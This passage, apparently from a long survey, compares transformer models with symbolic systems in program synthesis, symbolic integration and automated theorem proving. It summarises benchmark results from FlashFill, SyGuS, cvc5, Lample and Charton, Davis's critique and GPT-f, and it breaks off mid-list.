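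FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, gets round this by restricting the language and working backwards from the output. A user types one or two examples of the result they want, and FlashFill fills in the rest of the column. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) describes its language as common text patterns, cutting and joining of strings, and a limited kind of loop. Its designers chose operations that a program can run in reverse. If "Ada Lovelace" must become "Lovelace, A.", the output has 12 characters and so 78 possible substrings. For each one, FlashFill can work out which operations would produce it, such as copying the second word of the input, and then join the pieces. The work grows at a manageable rate with the length of the text, instead of exploding with the length of the program.

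Other synthesisers start from a logical formula. Alur, Fisman and colleagues (2019), in *SyGuS-Comp 2018*, define syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS, as finding a function that satisfies a formula and also belongs to a given grammar, which lists the permitted building blocks. Five solvers competed that year on more than 1,600 problems. Many such solvers pair the search with a checker that can reason about all inputs at once. To find a function f(x, y) that is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them, the two might proceed like this:

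1. The search proposes x. The checker returns a counterexample, x = 0 and y = 1, where the answer 0 is less than y.
2. The search proposes y. The checker returns x = 1 and y = 0.
3. The search proposes x + y, which passes both stored cases. The checker returns x = 1 and y = 1, where the sum, 2, equals neither input.
4. The search proposes "if x ≥ y then x, else y". The checker proves that no integers break it, and the search stops.

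Hybrid systems use a neural network to guide the search. DeepCoder, the 2017 system by Balog and colleagues, predicts which functions a program will call. If it correctly narrowed 20 functions to five, the number of possible eight-call chains would fall from 25.6 billion to 5⁸, or 390,625. DreamCoder, by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, instead enlarges the language by building a library of reusable functions from its solutions to training problems. Adding five functions that each did the work of two old ones would raise the total to 25 but could shorten the chain to four calls, which would also give 390,625 possibilities (25⁴).

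The savings are smaller in practice. *Grammar Filtering For Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2020) describes a learned filter that removes parts of the grammar before the solver CVC4 starts searching. On 64 string problems, the filter cut the total time from 1,305 to 683 seconds.

### Python from a description

A transformer writes code from a description one token at a time, rather than enumerating programs. Austin and colleagues trained models of up to 137 billion weights on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, with no specially collected source files. They tested the models on 974 short Python problems, such as sorting a list by merge sort, each with a one-sentence description and three tests. Given three solved examples in the prompt, the largest model solved 59.6 per cent of the test problems. Fine-tuning on 374 further problems added about ten points at most model sizes.

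The 80 attempts allowed per problem leave room for some guessing, but the description greatly narrows the guesses. A model that gives the correct program a probability of 1 in 80 will produce it at least once in 80 independent attempts about 63 per cent of the time. Eighty random draws from the 25.6 billion chains above would almost never succeed.

Some wrong programs passed the tests. One problem was to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution by the best model deleted all occurrences but passed because no test string contained the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems, and the number solved fell from 33 to 29.

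Santoro and colleagues base their claim about programming on the work of Austin and colleagues, who never compared their models with a symbolic synthesiser. Austin and colleagues mention SyGuS only to exclude it as a "closed-domain" benchmark, because they wanted to test general-purpose languages. Their results show that transformers could do a task that symbolic systems mostly could not attempt, but not that transformers beat symbolic systems on a task both could do.

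The closest these benchmarks come to comparing transformers with symbolic or hybrid systems is a set of mathematical word problems that can be answered in either Python or a small special-purpose language. With only a few examples in the prompt, the largest model got 33.4 per cent right in Python and 16.7 per cent in the small language. Fine-tuning on about 19,000 problems raised these scores to 81.2 and 83.8 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 83.8 as the Python score, but its detailed results give it for the small language. A transformer can therefore learn an unfamiliar formal language from enough examples. This supports Santoro and colleagues' emphasis on full training, but the test did not include a symbolic or hybrid system.

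### Programs from examples

Li and Ellis ran the comparison three years after the claim. They tested language models on the kind of task FlashFill handles, in which examples are the only specification. The tasks involved functions over lists, text editing and simple line drawings.

Off-the-shelf models did poorly, so Li and Ellis fine-tuned one, DeepSeekCoder, to recover a program from its inputs and outputs. To make the training data, they wrote a small set of seed programs by hand, had a language model produce many variations with inputs, and ran every program to get its outputs. At test time the model proposes many programs, and ordinary software runs them and discards those whose outputs don't match the examples.

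On a hard set of text-editing problems, the fine-tuned model gave correct results on unseen inputs for 82 per cent of problems, compared with 33 per cent for FlashFill. The model also did better than the best earlier symbolic search on list functions, and better than DreamCoder on the drawings, solving 90 per cent of them. Part of the advantage comes from Python. The model could number the lines of a poem, a task that mixes arithmetic with text, and could expand "NY" to "New York" by writing out a table of states that no user had supplied.

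This result is the best direct support for the 2021 claim about programming, but the margin over FlashFill overstates the transformer's advantage over symbolic systems. In 2023, Microsoft researchers published a stronger symbolic successor, FlashFill++. They report only how often it finds at least one correct program, whether or not it would choose that program. On this measure, FlashFill++ scores about 100 per cent and the fine-tuned model scores 88 per cent. The transformer beat the version of FlashFill that Li and Ellis could run in Excel, but only came close to the best symbolic tool.

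The model also depended on practice problems like those in the test. A smaller version scored 76 per cent on the hard text problems after training on others from the same collection, but 59 per cent after training on an easier collection. A symbolic search needs no assumption about which problems users will bring, although it fails on any that its language cannot express. Li and Ellis narrowed the gap by letting the model attempt unsolved problems from the new collection and adding its successes to the seed set. This raised scores by about ten points or more in each domain, but the model still failed on drawings very unlike those it could already solve.

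The fine-tuned model almost never found a correct program on its first attempt. It needed tens or hundreds of attempts, which took a few minutes on a specialist graphics processor, whereas FlashFill runs inside a spreadsheet on an ordinary laptop. The method is arguably still a search, with a transformer instead of an enumerator proposing candidate programs, and Li and Ellis place it in that tradition. They suggest that a language model's tendency to guess wildly helps here, because checking the guesses against the examples removes the wrong ones.

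### Programs from logical formulas

A logical specification suits a symbolic solver better than a set of examples does, because it covers every input. Li, Parsert and Polgreen (2024), in *Guiding Enumerative Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gave 609 problems from the SyGuS competition to GPT-3.5 and to cvc5, the successor to CVC4. GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned and had up to six attempts at each problem. Li and colleagues replaced the functions' names with generic ones so that the model could not infer from a name what the function should do.

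| Type of problem | Number | GPT-3.5 | cvc5 | GPT-3.5, then guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations on strings of bits | 384 | 137 | 292 | 305 |
| Whole-number arithmetic | 87 | 54 | 43 | 65 |
| Loop invariants | 138 | 112 | 80 | 118 |
| Total | 609 | 303 | 415 | 488 |

Li and colleagues conclude that formal synthesis algorithms easily outperform the language model. That is true of the total number solved, which the bit problems dominate, but GPT-3.5 solved more arithmetic and loop-invariant problems than cvc5 did.

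Proving that a loop is correct usually requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts, stays true after each pass, and implies the desired result when the loop stops. Suppose a loop starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and, while x is below 10, adds 1 to x and 2 to y. The invariant "y = 2x and x ≤ 10" proves that y ends at 20, because the loop stops only when x has reached 10. A checker can easily confirm a proposed invariant, but the invariant isn't written in the code. A search program has to build it piece by piece, while someone who has read many loops may see it at once.

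The length of the solutions supports this reading. Those that only GPT-3.5 found were on average 4.7 times as long as those that only cvc5 found. The problems that cvc5 solved and the guided searches missed tended to have complicated constraints and short solutions with rarer operators, such as those that act on individual bits. An enumerator tries short programs first, whether their operators are rare or common. A language model can find longer programs if they resemble those in its training data.

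The hybrid in the last column uses the model's answers even when they are wrong. Li and colleagues counted how often each building block appeared in the model's failed answers, turned the counts into probabilities, and had a search try the likelier programs first. This worked because the wrong answers were often nearly right, for example with two operators in the wrong order. The hybrid's total, which includes the problems GPT-3.5 solved on its own, was 73 higher than cvc5's. *Distance-Guided Search in Program Synthesis with Imperfect LLM Solutions*, a 2026 conference paper, takes a similar approach and gives priority to candidates whose structure resembles the model's draft.

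GPT-3.5 is long out of date. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and Qwen, an open model with 32 billion weights. They tested four types of problem and chose a leading symbolic tool for each.

| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions from a formula and a grammar (SyGuS) | 148 | cvc5: 137 | 143 | 96 |
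| Controllers from rules about time | 433 | ltlsynt: 396 | 229 | 50 |
| Missing parts of network protocols | 171 | PolySemist: 140 | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | Cataclyst: 41 | 41 | 39 |

GPT-5 outperformed cvc5 on SyGuS, reversing the 2024 result, although the two comparisons used different problems. Egolf and colleagues took their problems from the test files that cvc5's developers keep with its source code. This probably favours cvc5, since developers use such files to check that their solver still works. The files are also public, so some may have been in GPT-5's training data.

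The large gap is in the second row. The task is to build a controller that runs indefinitely and reacts to whatever its surroundings do. Typical rules might be that every request eventually gets a response and that no two users hold the same resource at once. A symbolic tool can treat this as a game between the controller and its surroundings, and derive the controller from a winning strategy. The symbolic tool ltlsynt solved 143 problems that neither language model could solve in any format. GPT-5 solved only 150 problems when it wrote its controllers in a low-level circuit format, and did better in a readable modelling language.

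Some of GPT-5's failures came from the set-up. Egolf and colleagues asked it once per problem, capped the length of its output and gave it no feedback, because they wanted to measure what a model does alone. On the controller problems it hit the cap 72 times, and in 41 cases the checking software timed out. OpenAI has released stronger models since. No one had fine-tuned GPT-5 for these tasks, so the result does not test the 2021 claim about fully trained transformers. But GPT-5 had the advantage of running on far more powerful hardware than the symbolic tools.

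The ranking on the protocol problems depended on the rules. The solver had to fill gaps in an existing protocol using only expressions from a given grammar, which PolySemist needs to keep its search small. Under this rule, PolySemist scored 140 and GPT-5 scored 136. When Egolf and colleagues removed the restriction, GPT-5's score rose to 149. The second test is probably more relevant to a user who only wants a working protocol.

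### What symbolic tools still do better

One advantage of the symbolic tools is speed. On the SyGuS problems that it solved, cvc5 took 1.8 seconds on average, and GPT-5 took 28.7. On the controller problems, ltlsynt averaged 4.6 seconds and GPT-5 averaged 107. Cost is less of an issue, since the 148 SyGuS queries to GPT-5 cost $2.62 in total.

A symbolic search keeps track of the candidates it has ruled out. Egolf and colleagues gave Qwen the same prompt repeatedly until it succeeded or time ran out. On one recursive function, it made 516 proposals, only two of them distinct. On the protocol problems, fewer than half of its 16,824 answers were distinct. Feedback from the checker would presumably reduce the repetition, but the model would then be part of a hybrid.

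The more important advantage is correctness. Ltlsynt and cvc5 derive programs by methods that guarantee they meet the specification, a property called correctness by construction. A language model offers no such guarantee, so the user needs a separate checker. Once the checker accepts a program, it is as trustworthy as one from a symbolic tool. Language models are therefore at a disadvantage when nobody can check their programs in time, as in the 41 cases above. Some symbolic tools also lack a full guarantee. Cataclyst tests its recursive functions by searching for counterexamples, so it could in principle accept a faulty one.

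Symbolic methods can also prove that a task is impossible. Li and colleagues count a proof that no suitable function exists as a solution to a SyGuS problem. A language model's 500 failed attempts do not prove that no solution exists. Egolf and colleagues used only controller problems known to have solutions, to avoid confusing the language models. Their comparison therefore did not test whether the systems could recognize impossible specifications, which matters to engineers because they often write specifications that contradict themselves.

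### Long software tasks

The programs in these contests are tiny. GPT-5's answers to the protocol problems averaged about 70 tokens. To measure work on the scale of a programmer's day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them with people instead. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, had models attempt the same tasks, and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine-learning research. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to each model's results:

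P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If k were 0.9, a task twice as long as the horizon would have a success rate of about 35 per cent.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra also reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

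No symbolic synthesiser has competed at this length, mainly because most software has no formal specification. Suppose a shop wants to let customers change their delivery address after ordering. Before a solver like cvc5 could start, someone would have to define in logic what an order is, when it is too late to change one, what happens to the delivery charge, and how all of this fits with the rest of the shop's code. Writing that specification could take longer than writing the program. Even with a specification, the search would be infeasible, because the 20-function language above allows about 10¹³⁰ programs of 100 calls. A transformer can start from the request itself because its training data included many ordinary requests and the code that answered them. The models in METR's tests also work as agents that can run their code and read the errors, so their results depend partly on software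 with fixed rules.

Transformers lead on these tasks because no other kind of system can attempt them. This is a greater practical advantage than a few extra points on a shared benchmark, but it is not a measured win over a symbolic system. Programming contests don't provide one either, because when OpenAI compared systems with and without hand-built strategies at a programming olympiad, both kinds used transformers.

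The hours are uncertain. Cotra gives the range for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had to estimate the human time for many of them. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Even after these corrections, the tasks are far longer than any in the synthesis contests.

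The scores also favour work that a machine can check, which is the easiest kind to train models on. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

A score based on finished programs doesn't show how a system produced them. Cataclyst and GPT-5 each solved 41 of the 42 recursive functions. Cataclyst tested an average of about 500 candidates per solved problem, in an order that anyone can inspect. GPT-5 gave one answer to each problem, and its score is the same whether it worked the answer out or had seen something like it before. Austin and colleagues' largest model wrote working programs for most of their problems, but when given a correct program and an input, it predicted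 the output less than 30 per cent of the time. That is a reason to doubt that a model that can write code can also follow it. Later models are far more capable, but the pass rate alone would not have shown that gap.

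## Integrals and equations against computer algebra

Computer algebra systems have the longest record of commercial success of the systems that Santoro and colleagues' claim covers. The claim rests on a comparison that is mainly about integration, which means finding a formula whose derivative, or rate of change, is a given formula. Differentiation is mechanical because a few rules cover every operation, but no short list of rules always works for integration. Some formulas, such as e^(x²), have no elementary integral, meaning one made from arithmetic, powers, exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric functions and their inverses.

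A procedure that Robert Risch published in 1969 can in principle find an elementary integral or show that none exists. A full description takes more than 100 pages, and no system implements the whole procedure. Mathematica and similar programs combine parts of it with lookup tables, pattern matching and a shortcut called the Risch–Norman method (Desmond, 2026, *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*). The method assumes a template for the answer, differentiates it and solves for the unknown coefficients. For 2x cos(x²), the template might be a·sin(x²). Its derivative is 2a·x cos(x²), so a must be 1. Symbolic systems therefore also guess the form of the answer, but they use templates that people wrote.

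### Integration as translation

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, treated integration as translation from a problem into its answer. For the integral of 2x cos(x²), the process goes as follows:

1. **Tree.** A program writes the formula as a tree. Multiplication is at the top, with 2 on one branch and a second multiplication on the other. The second multiplication joins x to the cosine of x².
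2. **Sequence.** The program lists each operation before the things it acts on, giving "× 2 × x cos pow x 2", where "pow" means "to the power of". This order, called prefix notation, needs no brackets. (Each number also has a token for its sign, left out here.)
3. **Translation.** The transformer produces "sin pow x 2", which is sin(x²).
4. **Check.** SymPy, a free computer algebra system, differentiates sin(x²), subtracts the original formula and gets zero, so the answer is correct. If the transformer had proposed 2 sin(x²), the difference would have been 2x cos(x²), and SymPy would have rejected it.

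A symbolic system does the checking, but it does not need to know how to integrate.

Lample and Charton made 40 million of their 80 million integration problems backwards, by generating random formulas, differentiating them, and storing each derivative as the problem and the original formula as the answer. Another 20 million came from running SymPy's integrator on random formulas ("forward" problems), and 20 million from integration by parts, a textbook rule for products. The formulas had up to 15 operations, which allows about 10³⁴ possibilities, so the network could not have memorised them all.

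They also trained transformers on differential equations, which relate an unknown function y to its own derivatives. Here too they started from the answer. For example, they could start from y = x log(c/x), where c can be any constant. Solving for c gives c = x·e^(y/x), and differentiating both sides removes c and leaves the problem xy′ − y + x = 0. First-order equations like this one involve only y′, and second-order equations also involve its derivative.

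Lample and Charton tested the transformers on 5,000 held-out problems of each kind, then compared them with commercial systems on 500, because running those systems on all 5,000 would have taken too long. The integrals in the comparison were all backward problems, since a computer algebra system had already solved every forward one. Mathematica had 30 seconds per problem, while the transformer usually needed less than a second. The transformer was allowed one, ten or 50 candidate answers, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed the check. The table gives the percentage of problems each system solved.

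| System | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Maple | 67.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Matlab | 65.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Transformer, 1 candidate | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| Transformer, 10 candidates | 99.6 | 94.0 | 73.2 |
| Transformer, 50 candidates | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

The transformer beat Mathematica on integrals with its first answer, but on second-order differential equations it did so only when a symbolic checker could pick out the correct answer from several.

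### Davis's objections

Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, called the result impressive but the claim to outperform Mathematica "very much overstated". Some of his objections are stronger than others, and several can be tested against later work.

**Choice of problems.** Differentiating a random formula usually makes it longer. The backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their answers 21, and Davis thought the makers of Mathematica had little reason to prepare for such a special class. Later results suggest he was right about how much the choice of problems matters. SymPy solved 30 per cent of the backward problems, but 95.1 per cent of 49,538 problems that Desmond made by differentiating much shorter formulas. Mathematica solved 95.9 per cent of Desmond's problems. On the test set in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths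 and weaknesses* (2021), Mathematica scored 98.30 per cent and a combination of eight learned models scored 99.79, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with about 15 on the backward problems.

The transformer's results depended at least as much on the choice of problems. After training on backward problems alone, it solved 27.5 per cent of forward problems, even with 50 candidate answers per problem, and it failed on formulas as simple as x⁵ sin(x). Training on all three kinds raised the score to 94.3 per cent, but more data helped only with the kinds of problem that someone had thought to generate. The test problems may also have been too similar to the training data. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) points out that Lample and Charton's data contain many nearly identical formulas, which makes it hard to keep the training and test sets independent.

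**Simplification.** Davis gave the example of integrating sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)), which always equals 1, so the integral is x. Lample and Charton's programs simplified such formulas away before training, and Charton told Davis that the system could not have solved this kind of problem. Davis added that rule-based systems solve such problems quite easily.

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) applies a version of this test to large language models. It disguises 100 university-level problems by inserting expressions that equal 1, such as sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). SymPy solved 21.9 per cent of the disguised problems and GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent, but the reasoning models o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 79.0 and 84.7 per cent without running any code. These scores cover all topics, and only 30 of the original 100 problems were integrals. Davis's point holds for the 2019 transformer,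 but by 2025 the better language models solved far more disguised problems than SymPy did.

Mathematica also failed on some integrals because it did not simplify the expression. One test problem had −16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1 under a square root. Mathematica failed on this form but found the integral when Lample and Charton rewrote the polynomial as 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)².

**Formulas with no elementary integral.** Every test problem had an elementary integral, because each was built from its integral. Davis noted that most random complicated formulas have no elementary integral, and that on these Mathematica would give up or run out of time, while the transformer would always give a wrong answer. Desmond's work gives an idea of how common such formulas are. He listed 628,400 formulas made from arithmetic, powers, roots and exponentials. Only 2.9 per cent had a derivative that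 was also on the list, so at most about 2.9 per cent of the formulas can have an integral on the list, though some of the others have longer integrals that are not on it.

Checking the transformer's candidate solutions resolves most of this objection. If SymPy rejects every candidate, the user gets no answer, as when Mathematica fails. But the checker must determine whether two very long formulas are equal, which no program can do in every case. As in program synthesis, a transformer's failure to find a solution also doesn't prove that none exists, whereas a complete version of Risch's procedure could often settle whether one does.

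The transformer had a narrower scope than Mathematica. It handled only one variable, x, and built its formulas from whole numbers between −5 and 5. It could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), where a stands for any constant, and Davis compared it unfavourably with a high-school student on such problems. Mathematica can also give answers in special functions, which have standard names but are not elementary. It searched through these in the differential equations test, although every expected solution was elementary, and Lample and Charton counted any answer containing them as a failure. None of the later experiments weakens this objection to the 2019 comparison.

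The time limit made little difference to the comparison. Mathematica solved 77.8 per cent of the integrals with five seconds each, 84.0 with 30 seconds and 84.6 with three minutes. Even if it had solved every problem still running after three minutes, it would have reached only 86.2 per cent. Barket, England and Gerhard (2025), in *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms*, criticise the scoring for treating a timeout like a wrong answer. Only the transformer gave wrong answers, and a user who cannot check them would much prefer a timeout.

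Symbolic systems gain more from trying other methods than from running longer. Desmond took 503 integrals that both SymPy and Mathematica had failed to solve and ran each system with several strategies, allowing ten minutes per strategy. This solved 270 of them. FriCAS, an open-source system with an unusually complete version of Risch's procedure, then solved 218 of the 232 that remained. Lample and Charton did not test FriCAS. They showed that a transformer could beat three commercial products on one kind of problem, but not that it could beat the best symbolic integration available.

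**Dependence on symbolic software.** Davis stressed that the transformer relied on 50 years of work on symbolic mathematics. Symbolic programs generated and simplified its training data and checked its answers. With the checker attached, it fits the definition of a hybrid system. The strongest reply is that the transformer scored 98.4 per cent on integrals when it gave one answer to each and the checker only marked the result. The trained network could therefore solve most of the test integrals alone, although its training depended on symbolic software.

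### Small changes to solved integrals

Davis argued mostly from the design of the experiment. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested Lample and Charton's published model on new problems close to ones it could solve. It integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly, but for 17 cos(83x) it gave sin(83x)/17 instead of 17 sin(83x)/83. It also integrated x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, but for their sum it gave x²⁰⁵/205.

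The table shows how often the model failed. In all rows except the first two, Welleck and colleagues started from functions that the model had integrated correctly.

| Problem | First answer wrong (%) | All ten answers wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a·cos(bx), with a and b up to 100 | 28.2 | 20.7 |
| a·x⁴², with a up to 100 | 45.5 | 6.1 |
| Solved validation problem times a constant | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| Sum of two solved validation problems | 15.0 | 14.5 |
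| Sum of four solved validation problems | 79.2 | 69.0 |
| Sum of two solved powers of x | 84.9 | 72.4 |

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, and a computer algebra system applies this rule in one step. The transformer trained on 80 million examples that obeyed the rule but did not learn to apply it reliably. Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted this gap, and here the rule is exact and the training data contain no mistakes. The sums of validation problems were no longer than formulas in the training data, so length alone cannot explain the failures. Length did matter elsewhere, as the transformer's first answer was wrong on 1.6 per cent of formulas with up to 15 operations, the training limit, and on 59.2 per cent of formulas with up to 35.

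Checking more candidate answers hides some of these errors. On simple exponentials, checking 500 candidates instead of one cut the failure rate from about 30 per cent to 3. But the network gave its first answer an average probability above 0.9 even where the correct answer was far down the list. Larger searches are also slow. Checking one candidate for each of 3,000 sums of powers took about five minutes, and checking 50 for each took more than two hours.

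### Letting a transformer choose the routine

A transformer can help with integration without writing any mathematics. Maple has 13 integration routines and tries them in a fixed order until one succeeds. Some routines have a guard, a short hand-written test that decides whether the routine is worth trying. In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer for each of 11 routines to predict whether it would succeed.

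The transformers were more accurate than all four guards they replaced. The Trager routine succeeds on 16 per cent of the problems that Maple's guard accepts and on 92 per cent of those that the transformer accepts. The guards are still faster, running in about a millionth of a second against about a tenth of a second for a transformer. A few of them are also proofs, so when one of these rejects a problem, the routine is certain to fail.

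Several of Maple's integration routines can often solve the same problem, but their answers vary widely in length. In a 2025 study, Barket and colleagues trained a model on a million integrals to rank the routines by the length of their answers. The model chose the best routine almost 90 per cent of the time on new problems from the same generators, and 73 per cent of the time on 13,040 problems from Maple's test suite, which includes user queries and bug reports. On 80 per cent of the suite, the chosen routine's answer was within 10 per cent of the shortest length, 17.3 percentage points more often than when Maple tried its routines in their fixed order.

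One of their examples resembles Davis's trick question. Asked to integrate r² cos²(x) + r² sin²(x), Maple returned a sum of two bracketed expressions containing sines and cosines, while the routine the model chose gave r²x. The model was less accurate on unfamiliar problems, as Lample and Charton's was, but a bad choice only wastes time or produces a clumsy answer, because Maple still does the integration. In this hybrid, learning can therefore improve the symbolic system without making it less reliable.

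### Language models on integrals

Lample and Charton's transformer could do only the mathematics they had trained it on. General-purpose language models can now integrate too, and reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, do it much better than earlier models. *LADDER* (2025) reports scores on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest in which most entrants get 15 to 30 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 80 per cent, while GPT-4o scored 42. A model with only 7 billion weights improved from 50 to 73 per cent after training on variants of integration problems.

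*ASyMOB* compares models with and without the ability to run Python code, which gives them access to SymPy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 100 original problems and on all 35,368 problems, most of which are variants with added symbols, different numbers or disguised expressions.

| Model | Original, no code | Original, code | All, no code | All, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
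| GPT-4o | 40 | 76 | 16.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 87 | 78.5 | 69.5 |
| o4-mini | 95 | 92 | 78.1 | 76.1 |

SymPy alone solved 39.2 per cent of the full set. It solved all the original problems, but only because Shalyt and colleagues had used computer algebra to validate them. Code helped the weaker model a great deal but did not help the reasoning models. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a direct call to SymPy also cannot solve the problems that the reasoning models still miss.

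Dividing the work better between a language model and a computer algebra system can still help. GPT-4o and the computer algebra systems each failed on one integral, but Mathematica solved it after Shalyt and colleagues told GPT-4o to simplify it by substitution before passing it on. Desmond found cases where computer algebra adds little beyond checking the answer. All six systems he tried, including FriCAS, failed on the same three integrals. The answer to one is eˣ√(x + e⁻ˣ). Desmond says that a person can guess these answers with a little trial and error, and that modern language models can identify them.

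The models in the table are general-purpose, whereas Lample and Charton trained theirs for a single task, and all the language models scored here date from 2025 or earlier. The language models' scores are therefore a low estimate of what transformers can do now.

### Why learning helped here

Integrals are easier to solve with a good guess about the form of the answer. Lample and Charton's example is a formula of the form y·y′/√(y² + 1), whose integral is √(y² + 1) whatever y is. The pattern is easy to spot if y is x², but much harder to match by rule if y is a long formula and the result has been expanded and rearranged. A network trained on millions of such results can guess what the answer looks like without working out each step.

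A proposed integral is easy to check by differentiating it, and differentiation can also generate as much error-free training data as needed. Davis saw this as a limit on what the experiment shows, since few real-world tasks come with unlimited, perfect examples. Translation does not, so the success of transformers there needs another explanation.

The transformer's mistakes fit this account. When integrating 17 cos(83x), it got the form, sin(83x), but missed the coefficient, which the Risch–Norman method would have found by solving 83a = 17. Its mistakes on sums of powers fit less well, because it got the form wrong too.

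A check by differentiation cannot show how a model found its answer. Welleck and colleagues asked the 2019 transformer to integrate the constant −136. The rule for constants gives −136x. The transformer wrote x² − x(x + 130) + 2x, which simplifies to −128x. With 138 instead of 130, it would have simplified to −136x, and SymPy would have marked it correct.

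## Olympiad problems, theorem proving and research mathematics

Unlike with a proposed integral, someone has to check every step of a proof, and even experts publish proofs with errors. But if the author writes each step in a formal language, a proof checker can check the steps instead, and a system can then guess freely as long as the checker rejects the bad guesses.

Programs have proved theorems since artificial intelligence began as a field. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. For the next six decades nearly all progress came from better rules and faster search.

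### How an automatic prover searches

An automatic theorem prover takes axioms and a conjecture, both written in formal logic, and looks for a proof without human help. Two of the strongest are Vampire, from Andrei Voronkov's group at the University of Manchester, and E, by Stephan Schulz. Both assume that the conjecture is false and combine statements until they reach a contradiction. Suppose the axioms are that Ann is a parent of Bob, that Bob is a parent of Cat, that any parent of a person is an ancestor of that person, and that any parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. To prove that Ann is an ancestor of Cat, a prover could go as follows:

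1. It assumes that Ann is not an ancestor of Cat.
2. Any parent of an ancestor is an ancestor, so no child of Ann is an ancestor of Cat.
3. Bob is a child of Ann, so Bob is not an ancestor of Cat.
4. Any parent is an ancestor, so Bob is not a parent of Cat. This contradicts an axiom, and the proof is complete.

Nothing identifies these steps as useful in advance. The prover could also have derived that Ann is an ancestor of Bob, which is true but does not help with this proof. If the axioms listed the parents of everyone in a city, the prover could derive millions of such facts.

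The theorem provers Vampire and E keep two piles of statements. They repeatedly take one statement from the waiting pile, combine it with everything in the finished pile, and add the results to the waiting pile. If every pair of statements gave one new statement, 20 axioms would become 210 statements after one round, about 22,000 after two and more than 240 million after three. Real provers generate far fewer, because most pairs do not combine and the software deletes statements that follow from simpler ones. The waiting pile still grows quickly, so success depends on which statement the prover takes next. The traditional rule is to take the shortest one most of the time and the oldest one occasionally. Short statements are quick to process, but this rule does not consider whether a statement helps with the goal, as a mathematician would.

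This method can settle open questions when the axioms are few. In 1996 William McCune's prover EQP solved the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about the axioms of Boolean algebra, after searching for about eight days. Three short equations state the whole problem, so EQP had little irrelevant material to combine. A theorem in number theory may rest on thousands of earlier ones, and a prover that loads them all has mostly irrelevant material to combine.

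Learning can improve a prover's choice of statements without changing its logic. Jakubův and Urban reported in *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (2019) that a learned selector improved E's performance on a large mathematical library by 70 per cent when E used a single search strategy. In 2025 Martin Suda trained a small neural network to choose statements for Vampire, which then solved 20 per cent more new problems than it did with the strategy the network had learned from. As with the models that choose Maple's integration routines, a bad choice wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

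### GPT-f and the missing expression

Some proofs need an expression that appears in neither the axioms nor the goal. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses the product of a list of primes plus one, a number the theorem doesn't mention. In 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI argued in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* that automatic provers had a major weakness in producing such expressions, and that a language model might supply them.

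GPT-f worked with the proof checker Metamath, in which each proof step names an earlier theorem and states what to substitute for its variables. For example, one way to prove that 2 + 2 = 4 is to use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal fixes A and C, but the prover has to invent B. Choosing B = 3 + 1 leaves two easier goals, 2 + 2 = 3 + 1 and 3 + 1 = 4.

Polu and Sutskever trained a transformer on existing Metamath proofs to write such steps. The search runs in a loop:

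1. The transformer reads an open goal and writes several possible next steps.
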